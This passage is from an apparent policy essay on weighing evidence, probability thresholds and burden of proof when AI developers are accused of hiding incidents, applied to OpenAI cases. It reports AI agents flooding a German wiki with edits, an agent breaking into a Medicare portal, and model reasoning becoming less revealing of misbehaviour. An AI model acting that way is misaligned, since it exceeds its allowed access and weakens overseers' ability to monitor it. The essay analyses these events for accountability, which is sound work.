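ODNI bars analysts from putting a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. The university could write: "Larkspur's agent likely overwrote the archive. Our confidence is low because we rely on one file and have not seen the company's logs." ODNI also asks analysts to name, where appropriate, the findings that would change their judgement.

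These terms are too broad to replace the threshold. The 90 per cent needed for a public accusation falls inside the range for "very likely", so calling a cover-up very likely doesn't establish whether the evidence justifies naming anyone.

Congress demanded better statements of uncertainty in 2004. The National Intelligence University traces this to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and to the intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, which expressed high confidence in several claims that proved false. The university adds that agencies struggled to apply the directive because it did not define the confidence levels and each agency used its own criteria. An outsider who writes "low confidence" should therefore say what is missing.

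Thin evidence matters most when more is available. Suppose the university is 92 per cent confident that the four employees hid the incident, mainly on the word of one witness. Accusing them now has an expected loss of 0.08 × 9 = 0.72, and never accusing them has an expected loss of 0.92 × 1 = 0.92. If those were the only choices, the university should accuse them. But if it could obtain messages that would settle the matter, with a loss of 0.2 from the work and delay, it should get them first, because 0.2 is less than 0.72. If investigators had already read every surviving record and still arrived at 92 per cent, the university would have no reason to wait.

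A high probability can also come entirely from what other people did. In *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen describes a stadium with 1,000 spectators, of whom 499 paid and 501 climbed in without paying. The organisers pick one at random and sue him. The probability that he did not pay is 50.1 per cent, which meets the balance of probabilities standard, but most people would think it unjust to rule against him because the organisers have no evidence about him in particular.

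If 95 per cent of developers hid failed safety tests, that would similarly be an excellent reason to inspect them all, but it would not justify accusing Larkspur by name. Larkspur would face the same accusation whether or not it had hidden anything, so it would have no incentive to be honest. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi observes that most outside commentators believed the dismissed researchers, as one would expect given OpenAI's track record. That record can fairly affect the prior odds, but it contains no information about what happened in October 2026.

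### Who should have to prove it

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. In England, a newspaper that defends a libel claim by saying its story was true must prove that it was, and loses that defence if it can't. In the United States, under *Philadelphia Newspapers v. Hepps* (1986), a person who sues a newspaper over a story on a matter of public concern must prove that the story was false, so the newspaper wins if neither side can establish the facts.

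One argument for placing the burden of proof on developers is that they hold the records. In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window in Liverpool onto a man in the street, who could not say what had gone wrong. The court held that barrels do not normally fall out of windows without negligence, and left it to the warehouse's owner to show otherwise. Once a university has shown whose AI agent destroyed its archive, it is in much the same position as the injured man.

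Another argument is that developers create the risk. In several dangerous industries, operators must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain introduced this requirement for offshore oil and gas after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. An operator there may not run an installation until the regulator accepts its case. Similarly, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI to keep its model pause in place until independent oversight exists, Constantin reports.

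Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that inspectors could presume a party has broken the rules if it refuses to cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation. They add that an agreement could make the refusal itself a violation. In 1993, the International Atomic Energy Agency found North Korea in breach of its obligations after it refused inspectors access to two sites.

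Refusing an inspection is much stronger evidence of guilt if the party agreed to inspections in advance. Without an agreement, a refusal raised the university's estimate only from 57 to 67 per cent, because many innocent companies would refuse too. If, with an agreement, only 5 per cent of innocent companies refused and 90 per cent of guilty ones did, the likelihood ratio would be 18 and the estimate would rise to 96 per cent.

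Developers can object that nobody can prove something never happened. For example, in a statement on the dismissals, which Financial Express reprints, OpenAI's research leaders wrote that the company does not dismiss employees for raising concerns and never has. To prove this, OpenAI would have to open the file on every dismissal in its history, and even then the files might not record the real motives.

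A developer can answer a claim by showing that it searched where evidence would be, as Anthropic did when it reviewed 141,006 test runs. That search missed an intrusion, so it was not proof, but a developer only has to lower the claim's probability below the threshold. A search works well for events that leave logs but much less well for motives, because no search can establish that nobody in a meeting wanted to mislead the public.

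Requiring developers to disprove accusations could also be unfair, because an accusation that anyone can make in a minute can take a company weeks to answer. Lawmakers can limit this unfairness by shifting the burden of proof only after the accuser produces specific evidence, as SB 53 does for claims of retaliation.

The accused should also see the evidence. Before Reuters published its story about the wiki, OpenAI complained that Reuters and the researchers had declined its request to read the report, according to NDTV's *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*, which carries the Reuters text. An accuser may withhold a report for fear that the company will use an advance copy to publish its own version first, but the accuser should then not treat a vague first reply as evasion. Brundage and colleagues propose giving audited companies a structured chance to correct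 factual errors without influencing the conclusions, and accusers could do the same.

Fairness matters most when the accused are individuals. A Larkspur engineer does not own the company's records and may not be able to open the ones that would clear her, so the main argument for shifting the burden of proof does not apply to her.

The same goes for people whom a company accuses, such as the three researchers OpenAI dismissed. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports Korbak's claim that the company told him the reason only verbally, with no details of what he had said or when. OpenAI made the accusation and holds the records, so it should have to prove the accusation. If it prefers to keep employment matters private, readers should treat the charge as unproved. The researchers' accusation that OpenAI fired them for their advocacy is also unproved,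 although Korbak presented it as his belief.

The last objection is that companies will keep fewer records if they have to answer for what is in them. But they already have that incentive when accusers bear the burden of proof, because then the records can only hurt them. If developers bear it, an innocent company needs good records to clear itself, and missing records look more suspicious. Opponents can answer that a guilty company will still prefer a suspicious gap to an incriminating message, and that managers can discuss things aloud instead of in writing. A legal duty to keep certain logs would help prevent such gaps, but it wouldn't cover spoken conversations.

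The records also include what models write as they reason. Nolan reports that OpenAI, in its own tests, found a substantial decline in how much Astra's reasoning can reveal about misbehaviour. A developer that had to account for its agents' conduct would have a stronger reason to keep that reasoning readable.

On balance, who bears the burden of proof should depend on the decision. A developer that wants to run a risky system should have to show that it is safe enough. When outsiders have traced a specific harm to a developer's system, the developer should have to show what happened and when it knew. Whoever accuses named people of deceit should have to prove it.

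Someone independent also has to judge whether the developer has met its burden of proof. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that this job should take dozens of investigators with no relationship to the company. Such a panel would be slow and expensive to assemble, which is a reason to create it before the next incident.

### Four cases at five levels

The table applies these rules to four cases from earlier sections. The likelihoods use ODNI's terms and are judgements, not calculations. Evidence is strong if it includes an admission or records that opposing sides accept, moderate if it is a specific account that somebody could check, and weak if it comes from unnamed people or from guesses about motives. For Q* and the dismissals, nobody disputes which company was involved, so level two concerns the alleged cause.

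| Claim | Likelihood | Evidence | What would raise or lower the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| **German wiki** 1. Agents filled the site with messages | Almost certain | Strong | Lower: proof that somebody forged the edit history |
| 2. The agents were OpenAI's | Almost certain | Strong | Lower: logs showing that others ran many of them |
| 3. OpenAI knew before 4 September | Almost certain | Strong, but weak on the date | Raise: the first internal ticket, which would also give the date |
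| 4. It chose not to tell the public | Very likely | Moderate | Raise: a message weighing disclosure. Lower: signs that nobody considered it |
| 5. Staff blocked a wider investigation | Roughly even chance | Weak | Raise: a written refusal. Lower: an approved plan for a wider review |
| **Q\*** 1. Researchers sent a warning letter | Roughly even chance | Weak | Raise: the letter. Lower: a denial by its reported authors |
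| 2. It contributed to Altman's removal | Very unlikely | Moderate | Raise: board minutes that mention it. Lower: a full law firm report that does not |
| 3. The board received it | Unlikely | Weak | Either: a former director's testimony under oath |
| 4. The board chose to hide it | Very unlikely | Weak | Raise: a draft announcement that mentioned it |
| 5. OpenAI silenced people about it | Very unlikely | Weak | Raise: an order not to discuss the letter |
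| **Dismissals** 1. OpenAI dismissed the three | Almost certain | Strong | Nothing realistic |
| 2. Their safety advocacy was a reason | Roughly even chance | Weak | Raise: milder treatment of others for the same breach. Lower: equal treatment |
| 3. Managers knew the stated reason was a pretext | Unlikely | Weak | Raise: earlier messages about removing them. Lower: proof of a specific leak |
| 4. OpenAI withheld some of its reasons | Almost certain | Strong | Lower: publication of the full reasons |
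| 5. It meant to silence other staff | Unlikely | Weak | Raise: a message about deterring critics. Lower: freer contact with outside assessors |
| **Medicare** 1. An agent broke into the portal | Almost certain | Strong | Lower: server records that contradict both sides |
| 2. The agent was OpenAI's | Almost certain | Strong | Lower: logs showing another operator |
| 3. OpenAI knew by 12 August | Almost certain | Strong | Either: internal tickets, which might also show an earlier date |
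| 4. It chose to wait before telling the agency | Almost certain | Strong | Lower: proof that an earlier warning went astray |
| 5. It suppressed inquiry or speech | Very unlikely | Weak | Raise: an order not to contact Australia |

The ratings don't have to fall from one level to the next. OpenAI has almost certainly withheld some of its reasons for the dismissals, but it is much harder to establish whether its stated reason was a pretext.

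In all four cases, the evidence that anyone withheld information in order to hide it is weak. OpenAI's explanation for its silence about the wiki has some support, since the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting misalignment, as the company said in The Business Times' *OpenAI acknowledges agents' misuse of German wiki* (2026). But OpenAI did not need a standard to email the wiki's owner.

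No claim at level five comes near 90 per cent, so nobody should name people as conspirators in any of these cases. Most of the open claims pass the 5 per cent threshold for an inquiry, but Q* is a doubtful candidate. A law firm has already examined Altman's removal, and three years later there is less harm left to prevent, so the harm of not acting now rates below 19. Investigating the possible obstruction of a wider investigation into the wiki is a much better use of an investigator's time, because it would affect how OpenAI handles the next incident.

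### A statement that fits the evidence

Suppose a watchdog group wants to comment on the German wiki. If it said "OpenAI covered up a hack", it would be alleging an intent to conceal that nobody has proved and calling the event a hack, which OpenAI disputes. "Questions remain about OpenAI's conduct" would be safe but would leave out facts that are almost certain. The group should also include facts in the company's favour. Von Arx, one of the researchers who found the messages, told Reuters it seemed "extremely unlikely" that OpenAI had wanted its agents to do this, according to NDTV.

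The group should send OpenAI a draft, correct any errors, and then publish something like this:

> Between May and July 2026, AI agents made more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki, a German website for programmers. OpenAI has confirmed that the agents were its own, and we have seen no evidence that it wanted them to do this. OpenAI knew about the activity before researchers published it on 4 September, but has not said publicly when it first knew. It says it did not disclose the activity because it did not consider it a security incident. Two unnamed people told Reuters that officials kept the incident quiet while they dealt with the attack on Hugging Face. Four said that some colleagues, including legal advisers, resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denies that its legal team discouraged investigation of the incident. We have seen no documents that settle either point, and we do not accuse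 anyone of a cover-up. We ask OpenAI to publish the date of its first internal record of the incident and any record of a decision about disclosure. If the records show that staff knew in June and delayed disclosure to avoid bad publicity, we will call that concealment. If they show that staff were still establishing the facts in late August, we will say so just as publicly.
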